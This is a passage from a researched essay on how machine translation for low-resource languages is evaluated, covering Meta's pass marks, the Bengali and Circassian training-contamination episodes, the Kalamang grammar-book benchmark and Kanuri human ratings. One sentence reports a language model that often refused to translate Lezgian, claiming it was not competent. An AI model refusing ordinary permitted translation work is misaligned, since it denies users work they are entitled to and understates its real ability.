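Alastruey and colleagues say that a system understands a language if it can translate from that language into English, and that it generates a language if it can translate into it. Generating is usually harder than understanding, for both machines and people. Someone who knows Spanish can get the gist of a Portuguese newspaper without being able to write a sentence of Portuguese.

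Their pass mark for understanding is an average of 2.5 on XSTS+R+P. Nobody rated translations of John, so they predicted the ratings. They used MetricX and the English reference to score the BOUQuET translations into English that people had rated, then fitted a curve from MetricX scores to human ratings. Then they scored the English translations of John with MetricX and used the curve to predict their ratings. OMT-LLaMA passed in 440 languages and OMT-NLLB, a second version of the system, in 416. The old NLLB model passed in 221.

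The researchers say an average score of 2.5 roughly means that a system conveys the core meaning of a sentence in most cases, but the average doesn't guarantee this. If five sixths of the sentences get a 2, which means something important is wrong, and the rest get a 5, the average is 2.5. It is also 2.5 if three quarters get a 3 and the rest get a 1. The share of sentences without an important error could therefore be anywhere from 17% to 75%.

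With a pass mark of 3.5, the old and new systems all cover about 130 languages, so the doubling since 2022 is in languages where the translations are passable at best. Such translations could still help someone who wants to know what a letter is about. Some of the doubling may also be specific to the Bible, because the new system had trained on other books of the Bible in about 1,600 languages. The curve that predicts ratings from MetricX scores comes from modern paragraphs that no model could have memorized, so a model that had memorized the English text of John would get a good MetricX score and too high a predicted rating.

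The system fails to meet the paper's own pass mark in 1,120 of the 1,560 languages. The abstract describes it as close to solving the understanding part of the problem, but the numbers better fit the later statement that the researchers "remain far from completely 'solving'" translation for these languages.

The figure of about 1,200 languages for generation has a much lower threshold, because a translation only has to be measurably better than random to count. The researchers translated the Gospel of John from English into each language and scored the results with chrF++ and three other metrics, corrected for output in the wrong language. Other models' scores fell to about the level of random output after 300 to 400 languages, and OMT-LLaMA's did so after about 1,200, though a table elsewhere in the paper gives "around 1000".

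This is progress over models that produce nothing recognisable, and it suggests that the system has learned some of the words and spelling patterns of these languages. It doesn't show that a speaker could read the translations. Alastruey and colleagues acknowledge that none of their metrics can measure grammar or naturalness in these languages, so they can't tell how many translations are good enough without far more human ratings.

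### Who can rate, and whose standard counts

Evaluating one system in one direction across 1,560 languages would require about 4 million ratings, with three for each of the 854 sentences in BOUQuET's test portion. At a minute each, they would take about 67,000 hours. Meta's second round covered only the test portion because the researchers wanted to spread their budget over more languages.

Even with enough money, the right people may be hard to find. Alastruey and colleagues describe how young people in many of these communities have moved to the cities for work or study. Older speakers know the language best and usually also speak an official language such as Spanish or French. Younger speakers are more likely to know English but are less sure of their community's language. A company that recruits online for raters with good English will tend to find younger speakers.

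The raters' work is also hard to check. Meta gave them 20 practice sentences with known answers and ran programs to detect ratings they might have copied from each other. Its staff also reviewed about a tenth of the ratings by hand. When they couldn't read the language, they used machine translation if they could, so those reviews relied on the same kind of technology the raters were evaluating.

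Even excellent raters may disagree about what is correct. South Azerbaijani, spoken mainly in Iran, uses a Perso-Arabic script in which one letter can stand for either a vowel or an *h*. Some writers put an invisible character after the letter to mark the vowel. The FLORES translators often left this character out, and the checker who worked with Taguchi's team found spelling errors in 29 of the 50 sentences. Since usage varies, another checker might have accepted many of these spellings. Taguchi's checker also wanted to keep the English sound of a racing car's name, "Black Beauty", which the translator had translated into Azerbaijani.

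For FLORES-200, translators and reviewers agreed on a standard before they began. This makes the test set consistent, but a few people hired by a company choose the standard, and any system that follows a different one loses points. *No Language Left Behind* lists weak standardisation and heavy borrowing from neighbouring languages among the causes of unnatural translations. However, some speakers may use words at home that others consider excessive borrowing.

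The rating process tends to hide such disputes. Under the XSTS+R+P guidelines, a Spanish sentence that mixes Mexican and Argentine forms gets a 3. Raters can apply that rule to Spanish because they know which forms belong where. In a language without an agreed standard, two people from different valleys might each hear the other's ordinary speech as a mixture. Loanwords and switching between languages were common causes of disagreement in Meta's ratings. If two raters give a sentence a 5 and the third gives it a 2 for its dialect, the median is 5 and the score doesn't reflect the objection. If this happens often, the batch goes back for correction even though nobody has made a mistake.

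Evaluators could instead publish each rater's home region and preferred spelling with the scores, and collect references in more than one variety. Where speakers already recognise a body, evaluators could also consult it, as WMT did for Ladin and Ligurian. Developers could then tell whether a system scored low because it can't write the language or because it writes it as people do in a neighbouring area.

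## Bengali and Circassian: two claims of a newly learned language that did not hold up

A translation doesn't show how a system learned the language, even if speakers rate it highly. A language model may have worked out the rules from examples in the prompt, or it may have trained on millions of words of the language beforehand. Two public claims that a model had newly learned a language, one in 2023 and one in 2024, were wrong because the model had already trained on that language.

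### Bengali on *60 Minutes*

On 16 April 2023, the CBS programme *60 Minutes* broadcast an interview with Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and other developers, according to AIwire's *Sundar Pichai Interview Stokes Debate on True Capabilities of AI Chatbots* (2023). In one part, a Google program answered questions in Bengali. The correspondent, Scott Pelley, said it had adapted to the language on its own, without training in it. James Manyika, a Google vice president, added that after a little prompting in Bengali "it can now translate all of Bengali". BuzzFeed News identified the program as PaLM, a language model Google had presented the year before.

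The programme said the model "spoke in a foreign language it was never trained to know". Margaret Mitchell, who formerly co-led Google's AI ethics team, looked into this statement and wrote on Twitter the next day that it "appears to be a lie" (Mitchell, 2023). Google's paper on PaLM listed Bengali as 0.026% of the training data.

Pelley made the false statement, and Manyika did not repeat it in his quoted remarks. A Google spokesperson told BuzzFeed News that the company had never denied training PaLM on Bengali. The spokesperson said that PaLM had learned to complete sentences in many languages, but that Google had not trained it to translate or to answer questions. Pichai had gone further at the 2022 presentation, where he said, also incorrectly, that PaLM "has never seen parallel sentences between Bengali and English".

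### How much text is 0.026%?

PaLM's training data contained 780 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words. Bengali's share of 0.026% is about 203 million tokens, or 234 million if the share is rounded up to 0.03%. The Daily Beast reported roughly 194 million, from the PaLM paper. Fox News gave the share as 0.006%, which would be only 47 million tokens and doesn't fit the other reports. If a Bengali word takes four tokens on average, 200 million tokens are 50 million words, or as much text as 500 long novels, and the Fox figure would still be more than 100 novels.

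The percentage looks tiny because the rest of the collection is so large. Adding more English would shrink it further without removing any Bengali.

The same arithmetic applies to models that developers describe as English-only. Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, ran a language identifier on six collections of supposedly English text and estimated that each contained between 300,000 and 406 million tokens of other languages. The largest amount was in C4, a web collection whose creators had already filtered out pages that a classifier didn't recognise as English. The training data for RoBERTa, a 2019 model, was 0.78% non-English, or 222 million tokens, including about 44,000 of Bengali.

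These small amounts seem to matter. Blevins and Zettlemoyer tested how well a simple classifier could use RoBERTa's internal representations to label words as nouns, verbs and so on in dozens of languages. For the larger version of RoBERTa, accuracy correlated more strongly with the amount of text in each language (0.67) than with the language's similarity to English (about 0.30). This doesn't prove that the foreign text caused the ability, since they did not retrain the model without it. They thought a clean comparison was nearly impossible, because people can't check so much text by hand and automatic filters make mistakes. A filter that caught 99.9% of PaLM's Bengali would still leave about 200,000 tokens, several times as many as RoBERTa had.

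Writing new test sentences keeps the test out of the training data, but it doesn't prevent contamination by language, where the model was trained on a lot of other text in the same language.

### Translations that nobody added on purpose

Weeks after the broadcast, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) reported in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack* how many translations PaLM's training data contained. Cherry and Foster worked at Google, so they could search the data. They looked for documents that mixed English with one of 44 other languages, then used sentence embeddings to find sentences in the two languages with nearly the same meaning. They found more than 30 million pairs, including 43,046 for Bengali.

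Some of these pairs are probably mistakes, since a program found them and such programs are less reliable for smaller languages. A translation system trained on the French pairs scored 37.3 BLEU, close to the 38.1 scored by one trained on the same number of pairs from WMT's training data, but Briakou and colleagues ran no such test for Bengali. Even if nine in ten of the Bengali pairs were wrong, more than 4,000 real ones would remain. Google collected them incidentally, as part of web pages, books and conversations.

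To see how much such pairs matter, Briakou and colleagues trained smaller models on samples of PaLM's data, removing one kind of text after another. They replaced what they removed so that every model trained on the same amount of text. The table shows average BLEU scores for translation into English, with no example translations in the prompt. The high-resource languages are French, German, Spanish and Italian, and Bengali is one of the 29 low-resource languages.

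| Languages | Parameters | All data | No detected translations | No detected bilingual text | English only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-resource | 1 billion | 12.5 | 5.1 | 3.9 | 1.1 |
| High-resource | 8 billion | 24.0 | 22.2 | 22.4 | 17.3 |
| Low-resource | 1 billion | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Low-resource | 8 billion | 2.6 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 0.4 |

Documents with translations made up only 0.5% of the training data, yet removing them cut the smaller model's score in the high-resource languages by more than half. The larger model's score fell by less than a tenth. This gives some support to Google's milder claim, that a model can learn to translate without anyone training it to. Larger models seem to get much of the ability from text in each language separately. The experiment shows very little about languages like Bengali, because neither model could translate them and PaLM, with 540 billion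 parameters, was far larger than either.

The last column also shows how hard it is to keep a language out of the training data. The larger model still scored 17.3 after training on text that the filter had classified as English. Briakou and colleagues found that this ability to translate was limited to languages written in the Latin alphabet, and suggest that the model used foreign text the filter had missed and similarities between the languages.

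Manyika's remark about "very few amounts of prompting" can be checked against their results for the full PaLM. They asked it to translate 1,012 FLORES sentences from English into Bengali.

| Prompt | chrF | Output in Bengali |
|---|---|---|
| Language names in English, no examples | 27.8 | 66.5% |
| Language names in their own scripts, no examples | 43.5 | 99.5% |
| Language names in English, five example translations | 47.2 | 100% |

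Five examples raised the score by 19.4 points, but writing the word "Bengali" in Bengali script raised it by 15.7 points without any examples. Most of the gain therefore came from getting PaLM to write in the right language rather than from teaching it Bengali with five sentences. The linguist Emily Bender asked on Twitter what translating "all of Bengali" meant and how Google had tested it. A chrF score of 47 on sentences from Wikipedia's sister sites doesn't show that PaLM can translate all of Bengali, because the test leaves out dialects, jokes, poetry and most conversation.

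### Circassian in the prompt

In March 2024, the month Anthropic (2024) announced its Claude 3 models, a developer reported on X that the largest, Claude 3 Opus, had learned Circassian from a single prompt. Circassian is a language of the northwest Caucasus with very complex verbs and little text online. The developer had spent two years collecting 64,000 translation pairs between Russian and Kabardian, the eastern variety of Circassian, and attached about 5,700 of them to a new chat. Claude then translated sentences that were not among the pairs and explained their grammar.

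The developer later found that Claude already knew some Circassian without the pairs, and withdrew the conclusion. The translations may have been as good as the original post said, but they were no longer evidence that Claude had learned the language from the prompt.

Claude 3's training data, which ran up to August 2023, could have included Kabardian text, since the language has a small Wikipedia. The mistake is understandable, because someone who has struggled for years to find text in a language can easily assume that a general-purpose model has hardly any. PaLM's training data included more than seven times as many English–Bengali pairs as the developer put in the prompt, although Google's chief executive had said there were none.

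The pairs may still have helped. If Claude would score 40 on chrF without them and 48 with them, the pairs would add 8 points. That gain would be useful to a Circassian speaker, but it is much less than learning the language from nothing.

### The test before exposure

To measure what a model learned from a prompt, an evaluator has to first test it without that prompt. This is possible even with a closed model, which outsiders can use but not inspect, because each new chat can start from the same model if web search and memory of earlier chats are turned off. If the claim is about training, as it was with Bengali, only the developer can run the test, because it requires a version of the model from before the training or one trained without the language.

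The baseline has to come from a serious attempt to get a translation, because asking the model whether it knows the language isn't enough. Researchers working on Lezgian, another language of the Caucasus, found a language model that was fluent in it but often refused to translate on the grounds that it wasn't competent. An evaluator who counted those refusals as zeros would have credited any later success to the prompt. The Bengali results show that a model's translations can understate its ability even when it doesn't refuse. The evaluator should try several prompts in both translation directions and use the best score as the baseline.

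Two further comparisons would help. One is to vary the number of pairs. If 100 pairs work as well as 5,700, the model is probably not getting its vocabulary from the pairs. The other is to shuffle the pairs so that each Russian sentence is matched with the wrong Circassian one. The prompt would then contain the same words and spelling but far less information about what the words mean. A model that still translated well must have had most of its knowledge of Circassian before it was given the prompt.

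Prior exposure can also be tested without translation. Blevins and Zettlemoyer measured how well models predict hidden words in many languages, in bits per character, where lower is better. On average, RoBERTa was 0.87 bits worse than models trained on many languages, and BERT, an older model whose data contained only 1.3 million foreign tokens, was 2.51 bits worse. RoBERTa and BERT also split text into tokens differently, so the data doesn't explain the whole difference between them. But a model that predicts Circassian much better than a made-up language with the same letters was probably trained on some Circassian. This test works even if the model refuses to translate, but the evaluator needs the probabilities the model assigns to the text. Anyone can compute these for a model with published weights, but companies usually don't provide them for closed models.

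### Searching the data and choosing the test

Mitchell could refute the claim about Bengali in a day because Google had published a table of languages. Such a table can show that a language was present, but someone has to search the text to show that it was absent or that there were no translations. Even then, a language identifier may have labelled Circassian as another language written in Cyrillic. For a closed model with undisclosed data, only the company can search. Outsiders can roughly estimate the number of translation pairs from how much of the language is online, because the number of documents in a language closely predicted the number of pairs in PaLM's data, with a correlation of 0.94. Bengali had one pair for every 19 documents and Lao one for every five. At those rates, there would be roughly 500 to 2,000 pairs for 10,000 documents in a small language, though nobody has shown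 that the pattern holds for languages much smaller than these.

A model can also benefit from training on related languages. One trained on Adyghe, the western variety of Circassian, but not on Kabardian would already have learned much of Kabardian's grammar. Evaluators can check for this with a closed model by repeating the experiment in other languages with the same number of pairs. If the model does well only in languages whose relatives have plenty of text online, it is probably drawing on what it learned from those relatives.

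Test sentences should never have been online. For Claude 3, speakers could have used texts written after August 2023, or written new sentences and kept them private. This also works with closed models, but usually only for a while, because the evaluator has to send the sentences to the company's servers and a later model may train on them. New sentences can't replace the test before exposure, because Claude could translate Circassian sentences it had never seen partly because it had already learned some of the language.

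Both episodes involved older models, and it is probably harder to find a language that a current model hasn't trained on. Ruder wrote in *True Zero-shot MT* (2024) that most language models had probably trained on at least some text in most of the languages found on the web. There were about 1,500 of those, which leaves some 5,500 languages with little or no presence online. Researchers who want to know what a model can learn from a prompt can use one of these, or invent a language, as Petty and colleagues did with their formal grammars.

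## Kalamang: learning to translate from one grammar book

Kalamang has almost no text online. About 130 people speak it, most of them on the largest of the Karas Islands, off the coast of Indonesian New Guinea. The linguist Eline Visser described the language in a grammar of more than 500 pages, and in 2023 she, Garrett Tanzer and three others turned the book into a test, Machine Translation from One Book. A language model receives the book, a word list and a few hundred example translations in its prompt, then translates new sentences between Kalamang and English. A person who didn't speak Kalamang learned from the same materials and took the same test.

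### The benchmark

Ruder lists several reasons why Kalamang suits this purpose. It has no close relative with many speakers, so knowing a related language gives a model little help. It uses the Latin alphabet, and its speakers gave permission.

*Cartridges* (2025), a paper on compressing long prompts, describes the materials, which include a word list with English definitions, 375 pairs of sentences, the whole book as plain text, and a long excerpt with the chapters that Tanzer and colleagues thought most important for translation. Few models could read the whole book at once in 2023, so most prompts contained only part of it. One method searched the sentence pairs for words similar to those in the sentence to be translated and put only the matching pairs in the prompt.

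The test has 50 sentences for each direction, with one reference translation each. The scores below are chrF, out of 100.

| Translator | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| Best model in 2023 | 45.8 | 44.7 |
| Human learner | 57.0 | 51.6 |

### What Google claimed for Gemini 1.5

In early 2024 Google presented Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could take in about a million tokens, enough for the entire book. Slator's *Google AI Chief Touts Ultra Low Resource Machine Translation* reports the central claim, that the model could translate into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same materials. The comparison is with a learner rather than a speaker, and it covers only translation into Kalamang. For translation into English, Jeff Dean, chief scientist of Google DeepMind, reported a human rating of 4.36 out of 6, according to Computer Weekly.

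The human learner rated both the model's translations and their own. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (2024), Aycock, Stap and colleagues object that this could bias the result. The learner had a stake in the comparison and wasn't fluent enough to be sure which translations were right.

Shaw, Mee and colleagues (2025) report in *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* that Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 59.1 on chrF when translating into Kalamang, which they call better than the human score of 57.0. Petty and colleagues say the same research found that models fell short of the human. The two groups may have had different translation directions or different versions of Google's report in mind.

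Shaw and colleagues also ran the test with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in 2025. It scored 58.2 when translating into Kalamang with the grammar and the sentence pairs, and 17.4 with no materials. More recent papers have mostly used other sentences or other measures, so this is the latest score that can be compared with the human score.

### Fifty sentences and one learner

Shaw and colleagues resampled the test sentences and estimated a standard deviation of 3.0 points for GPT-4.1's score. Gemini's lead of 2.1 points over the human learner is smaller than that, so a different choice of sentences could easily have reversed it. The standard deviation is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of sentences, so reducing it to 1 point would take about 450 sentences instead of 50.

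Adding test sentences wouldn't show how much human scores vary, because only one person took the test. Nobody knows whether a second learner would have scored 45 or 65. Aycock and colleagues point out that the person could also learn from the test itself. Someone who works out a word in one sentence can remember it in a later one, while a model that gets each sentence in a separate prompt has no access to the earlier ones.

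With only one reference, a translator can also lose points for a choice that the sentence leaves open. The reference for *Ma kaleuna ning* is "He has a kidney-disease", but *ma* can also mean "she". In another test sentence, the reference treats *Camat* as a name, but with two of Aycock and colleagues' prompts the model wrote "District Officer", the word's meaning in Indonesian. The test sentences come from Visser's own online dictionary, so chrF may also reward a model for picking up her English phrasing from her book.

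The dictionary has been online since November 2020, so models could have trained on the test. *MiniMax-01* (2025), a report on a Chinese language model, suggests that rival models probably trained on Kalamang data, because they scored higher than MiniMax's model without materials in the prompt. If so, they learned little from it. In 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 12.0 on chrF++ when it translated Kalamang into English unaided. Mismatched English sentences scored 11.5 in the study of Uralic languages, so GPT-5.2's output was probably little better than unrelated English. Most of what models achieve on this test therefore comes from the prompt.

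### Explanations and examples

A grammar book contains explanations and example sentences with translations. An explanation might state that Kalamang marks the object of a verb with the ending *=at*. One example sentence is *bal se sor=at koraru*, "The dog has bitten the fish". Between the Kalamang and the English, a gloss labels each part: dog, already, fish with the object ending, bite. A model could translate "The dog has bitten the child" by copying this sentence and replacing the word for "fish", and it would get the ending right without using the rule.

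Aycock and colleagues split the book into two files, one with the example sentences and word pairs and the other with everything else. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash, a cheaper model than Pro, either one of the files or the whole book. They also merged the two sets of 50 test sentences and had the model translate all 100 in both directions. The scores here are chrF++.

| In the prompt | Words | Into Kalamang | Into English |
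|---|---|---|---|
| No materials | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Word list only | 9,000 | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| Examples only | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Examples, tidied up, with glosses | 22,700 | 33.7 | 32.8 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Examples chosen to match each sentence | 850 | 38.9 | 33.4 |

The examples alone worked as well as the whole book for translation into English, so Visser's explanations of how the language works, which make up four fifths of the text, added nothing there. A plain word list helped more than the explanations, especially for translation into Kalamang. The last row is the hardest to reconcile with the idea of learning from a grammar, because about 850 words of well-chosen examples beat the full book by 4.5 points into Kalamang and came within a point of it into English.

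For translation into Kalamang, the whole book did score 3.6 points higher than the raw examples. Aycock and colleagues attribute this to vocabulary, since the explanations also mention Kalamang words. The book contains 45.7% of the different words in the Kalamang references, and the examples contain 41.4%. Across 17 prompts, vocabulary coverage accounted for 84% of the variation in scores into Kalamang and 87% into English.

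That fit is weaker than it sounds. The matched examples in the last row came from a list of the book's sentence pairs, and the full list has the same coverage as they do, 46.3%. But the full list scored only 26.6 into Kalamang, 12 points less than the matched examples. If two prompts with the same coverage can differ by that much, the regression can't rule out that explanations added 2 or 3 points to the scores into Kalamang. A contribution of that size is much less plausible for translation into English.

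Aycock and colleagues also trained NLLB, Meta's older translation model, on the book's example sentences for an hour on a single processor. Without the book's explanations, it scored 34.2 when translating into Kalamang, about the same as Gemini with the whole book. It did worse into English, at 28.6.

They repeated the experiment with Nepali and Guarani, two languages that Gemini already knew to some extent, using 1,012 FLORES sentences for each. For Nepali, nothing in the prompt changed the score by more than a point. For Guarani, the explanations lowered the score from 26.6 to 19.3 into Guarani and from 41.3 to 34.5 into English, while the examples changed it by less than a point either way. A 2024 study by Jonathan Hus and Antonios Anastasopoulos, which Shaw and colleagues summarise, found a similar pattern with GPT-4 Turbo. In 13 of 16 languages, the model translated better with the book's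 dictionary and sentence pairs than with the full book.

So a model can learn to translate from a grammar book without learning much from the grammar in it. Tanzer and colleagues had seen signs of this, since their comparisons showed that the sentence pairs were critical. A model might still infer rules from the examples, such as the rule for *=at* from 50 sentences that contain it. The examples are arguably part of the grammar, since linguists choose them to illustrate rules. But a model might infer rules from any collection of translated sentences, and most people wouldn't call that learning a language from a book that explains it.

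Aycock and colleagues then tried a task for which explanations ought to matter more, writing the glosses for 97 Kalamang sentences. Gemini labelled 21% of the parts correctly with the explanations alone, 40% with the whole book and 45% with the examples. It did best, at 46%, with the examples plus a summary of Kalamang's features from a database that linguists use to compare languages. Aycock and colleagues conclude that models can use grammatical knowledge in the right form. A gain of less than a percentage point on 97 sentences is weak evidence for that, though the same summary also raised scores by up to 3 points on a test of telling real Kalamang sentences from scrambled ones.

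### Invented languages with exact answers

Petty and colleagues offer a partial reply. In their tests with invented languages, the prompt contained the rules but no example translations, so a model that succeeded can't have been matching examples. They illustrate the method with a fragment of English and Japanese, which includes these two rules:

VP → ⟨VB NP, NP VB⟩

NP → ⟨the box, hako wo⟩

Each pair of brackets has English on the left and Japanese on the right. The first rule makes a verb phrase (VP) from a verb (VB) and a noun phrase (NP), with the verb first in English and last in Japanese. The second translates one noun phrase. If another rule pairs "open" with *akemasu*, then "open the box" becomes *hako wo akemasu*. The subject comes first in both languages, so "I open the box" is *watashi wa hako wo akemasu*, and any other answer is wrong.

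With small grammars, GPT-5 was nearly perfect.

| Rules in the grammar | GPT-5, exactly right | GPT-5, chrF++ | GPT-5 mini, exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 97% | 99.8 | 98% |
| 837 | 91% | 99.2 | 58% |
| 4,037 | 75% | 97.0 | 8% |
| 8,037 | 49% | 90.9 | 1% |

The exact figures depend on the particular grammar and sentences. In another experiment, with a grammar of almost the same size, GPT-5 got only 21% right. It also did worse on longer sentences. Averaged over all grammar sizes, it translated 95% of the shortest sentences correctly and 73% of the longest.

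GPT-5 could still have translated most words correctly when its score fell to 49%. If it got each word right 96% of the time, independently, it would translate half of all 17-word sentences without a mistake. The sizes of the grammars suggest that Petty and colleagues kept the structural rules the same and added only vocabulary. With the largest grammar, ignoring word order would have raised the share of correct sentences only from 49% to 56%, so most of the failures involved wrong, missing or extra words. Changing the word order of the target language also made almost no difference. GPT-5 therefore seems to have had more trouble finding the right entry among 8,000 than applying the grammar.

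Petty and colleagues take this as evidence that models can translate from a description, contrary to Aycock and colleagues. It does refute the strongest sceptical view, that models need example translations. But Aycock and colleagues reported only that they found no evidence that models make effective use of the explanations in real grammar books. Petty's invented grammars include a translation for every word, whereas the Kalamang explanations on their own leave most words out. The invented grammars are also complete and unambiguous, while a linguist writes in prose, for other linguists, about a language with exceptions. Petty and colleagues themselves regard their results as an upper bound on one part of the task.

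### When someone else does the analysis

Perhaps models can use the rules in a real grammar but can't tell which ones apply to a given sentence. In *Reasoning over Grammar*, Pei, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this by picking out the relevant rules for each sentence and giving them to the models. They used Xibe, which about 30,000 people speak in northwest China, and Chintang, which about 5,000 speak in Nepal. Linguists have already analysed many sentences in both languages, marking each word's role and which other word it belongs to.

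In the ordinary version, the prompt listed the dictionary entries and grammar rules relevant to the sentence. In the other version, a program arranged the same rules into a step-by-step analysis of the sentence, from single words up to the whole, with blanks where the model had to fill in the meaning of each piece. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, translating Chintang into English. Another language model scored the translations from 0 to 100 for how much of the meaning they preserved.

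| Method | chrF | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary, word for word, no model | 15.8 | 35.2 |
| Entries and rules as a list | 20.8 | 24.4 |
| Entries and rules as an analysis | 31.2 | 45.6 |
| Training on completed analyses | 25.1 | 26.4 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 25.5 | 25.6 |

The analysis helped nearly every model tested. For the largest, with 31 billion parameters, it raised the judge's score from 43 to 65 in Chintang and from 60 to 63 in Xibe. But the judge scored Qwen's translations from the plain list lower than a word-for-word substitution from the dictionary, so Qwen's improvement started from a very low base.

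The last two rows come from models that had to produce the analysis themselves. After a few hundred training steps they used the right format, but they still often attached words to the wrong partners or chose the wrong sense. Pei and colleagues conclude that models can use grammatical information when someone supplies a reliable analysis, and that the bottleneck is producing one. But working out which rules apply where is much of what a person does when translating with a grammar book, so a model that needs the analysis done for it can't yet use the book without help. Their models were also small, so the study doesn't show whether the strongest models of 2026 would have the same difficulty.

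### Kanuri: asking speakers

None of the Kalamang scores is based on a native speaker's judgment. Shaw and colleagues wanted such judgments, so they turned to Kanuri, which has nearly 10 million speakers around Lake Chad but little digital text. They scanned a 373-page grammar from 1981 and extracted 2,001 sentence pairs. The grammar had never been digitised, so GPT-4.1 is unlikely to have trained on it. They also suspected that earlier tests had been too easy, so they wrote new English sentences, some with words from a Kanuri dictionary and others with terms from a glossary for aid workers.

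GPT-4.1 translated about 100 sentences of each kind twice, once with a dictionary and the whole grammar, and once with a dictionary and only the sentence pairs. A linguist with no significant knowledge of Kanuri translated 102 of the dictionary sentences using the dictionary and the grammar. Native speakers also translated all the sentences.

To measure fluency, Shaw and colleagues showed Kanuri speakers two versions of a sentence, one by a native speaker and one by GPT-4.1 or the linguist, and asked which sounded more natural. The speakers didn't see the English original. To measure accuracy, other speakers translated both versions back into English, and an English speaker chose the one closer in meaning to the original. In the published scores, 100% means equal to native speakers. The table halves these scores to show roughly how often judges chose the version by GPT-4.1 or the linguist,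 so 50% means equal.

| Sentences | Translator and materials | chrF | Chosen for fluency | Chosen for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | GPT-4.1, whole grammar | 17.7 | 4% | 11% |
| Dictionary | GPT-4.1, sentence pairs | 19.2 | 8% | 14% |
| Dictionary | Linguist, whole grammar | 19.3 | 6% | 13% |
| Aid work | GPT-4.1, whole grammar | 23.4 | 3% | 18% |
| Aid work | GPT-4.1, sentence pairs | 24.3 | 4% | 18% |

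Shaw and colleagues had expected the explanations to help with the aid sentences, which are further from the book's examples, but the scores were again nearly the same with and without them. Most of the differences in the table are too small to mean much. The accuracy scores in the first three rows, for example, correspond to about 10, 14 and 13 wins in 102 comparisons.

The linguist's row is the most relevant to the human baseline for Kalamang. With a grammar and a dictionary, the linguist did about as well as GPT-4.1, but judges preferred a native speaker's version over the linguist's about seven times in eight for accuracy, and more often still for fluency. If the Kalamang learner was in a similar position, a model could match the learner and still translate far worse than a native speaker. But this is again a result from one person, and a second linguist might have done better.

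Scores also depend heavily on which sentences are tested. GPT-4.1 scored 58 on Kalamang, but 33 on simple sentences from a Kanuri textbook and 19 to 24 on the new Kanuri sentences. Scores for different languages aren't strictly comparable, but the drop within Kanuri suggests that short sentences from a grammar or textbook overstate how well a model translates. In one bad case, the English sentence advised staying away from a person who is shouting in public. GPT-4.1's translation, when translated back into English, read "Whoever constantly investigates where meetings are being held should always be informed."

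Translating back into English adds its own mistakes. For example, "toad" came back as "salamander" in the native speaker's version and as "frog" in the other. These mistakes probably make good and bad translations harder to tell apart, so the gap in accuracy may be larger than the table shows.

### Taking the book away

A person who has learned a language can eventually use it without consulting a grammar book. Two projects from 2026 tried to get a model to do the same by training it on material derived from the grammar instead of putting the grammar in the prompt.

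Ravikumar, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *A Factorial Study of Synthetic Data Generation for Low-Resource Machine Translation*, generated training sentences from grammars of Kalamang, Tuatschin (a Romansh dialect of Switzerland) and Mandan (a Native American language of North Dakota). A program extracted example sentences, words and rules from the grammars. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then replaced a word in an example with another from the dictionary and used the rules to adjust the endings, producing up to about 7,700 new sentence pairs. Ravikumar and colleagues fine-tuned 32 versions of the same model on these pairs. The versions differed in the kind of word replaced, the number of new sentences, and whether Gemini saw short rules or whole sections of the book. The researchers tested the versions on translating 500 other sentences from each grammar into English and scored the translations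 with chrF++.

| Method | Kalamang | Tuatschin | Mandan |
|---|---|---|---|
| No materials | 11.3 | 22.3 | 10.5 |
| Sections of the book in the prompt | 27.8 | 23.5 | 11.2 |
| Training on the book's own examples | 12.7 | 26.4 | 13.1 |
| Training on new pairs, average of 32 versions | 14.7 | 25.4 | 10.4 |
| Training on new pairs, best version | 21.5 | 31.7 | 16.4 |

For Kalamang, even the best trained version did worse than the model that could consult the book. For the other two languages, the best trained version scored highest, but it was picked from 32 by its test score, which overstates how well a developer could expect to do. On average, the invented sentences made translations for those two languages slightly worse. Most scores for Mandan, which packs a lot of information into each verb, are no higher than those of mismatched English sentences in the Uralic study. All 32 versions used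 rules or sections from the book, so the comparison doesn't show how well simply swapping words would have worked. Ravikumar and colleagues had no native speakers to check the output, and they say they can't distinguish real competence from overfitting to the test.

*SIEVE* (Asawa, Dimakis and Zaharia, 2026) had more success with a general method for moving the contents of a prompt into a model's weights. The method splits the material into small units, generates practice questions, and produces an answer to each using only the relevant units. It then trains the model to give the same answers without those units in the prompt. On three tasks, including translation from Kalamang, the trained 8-billion-parameter model roughly matched or beat the same model with the materials in its prompt. Asawa and colleagues add that the Kalamang task depends more on memorising than on combining rules, which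 fits what Aycock and colleagues found.

### What a good score would show

A translator working with the book open is like a scholar who can use a dictionary and a grammar to translate from a language without speaking it. That skill is useful for a language with 130 speakers, and it is all the original test was built to measure, for the person as well as for the model. Asawa and colleagues removed the book, which shows that a model has retained something, but that may be only a stock of words and sentences.

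To test whether a model has used a rule, an evaluator could remove every example of one construction from the book and leave its explanation. Kalamang has an ending *=kongga*, which appears in a sentence meaning "This thing comes from the birth parent". If the prompt contained only Visser's account of the ending, and the model used it correctly on nouns it had never seen with that ending, it would have learned how to do so from the explanation. If the model succeeded only after the evaluator restored the examples, it would have learned from them, either by working out the pattern or by copying the nearest sentence. Testing the ending on unusual nouns and in longer sentences would help show which, because copying the nearest sentence would then work poorly.

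The average score can't show any of this. When Gemini had only the examples, it translated the sentence about the man with the kidney disease as "He is sick", which is vague but true. With the whole book in its prompt, it wrote "He/She is not sick". It had apparently learned from Visser's prose that the pronoun covers both sexes, but it got the most important fact wrong.

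## Minimal pairs: testing grammar without translation

A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one grammatical feature, where only one is correct. An evaluator could use one to test whether a model has learned a particular rule, which a translation score doesn't show. For example, the Kalamang sentence *bal se sor=at koraru* ("The dog has bitten the fish") marks its object with the ending *=at*. If speakers reject the same sentence without *=at*, a model that has learned the rule should give the full version a higher probability. The test uses only one language, so it needs no reference translation.

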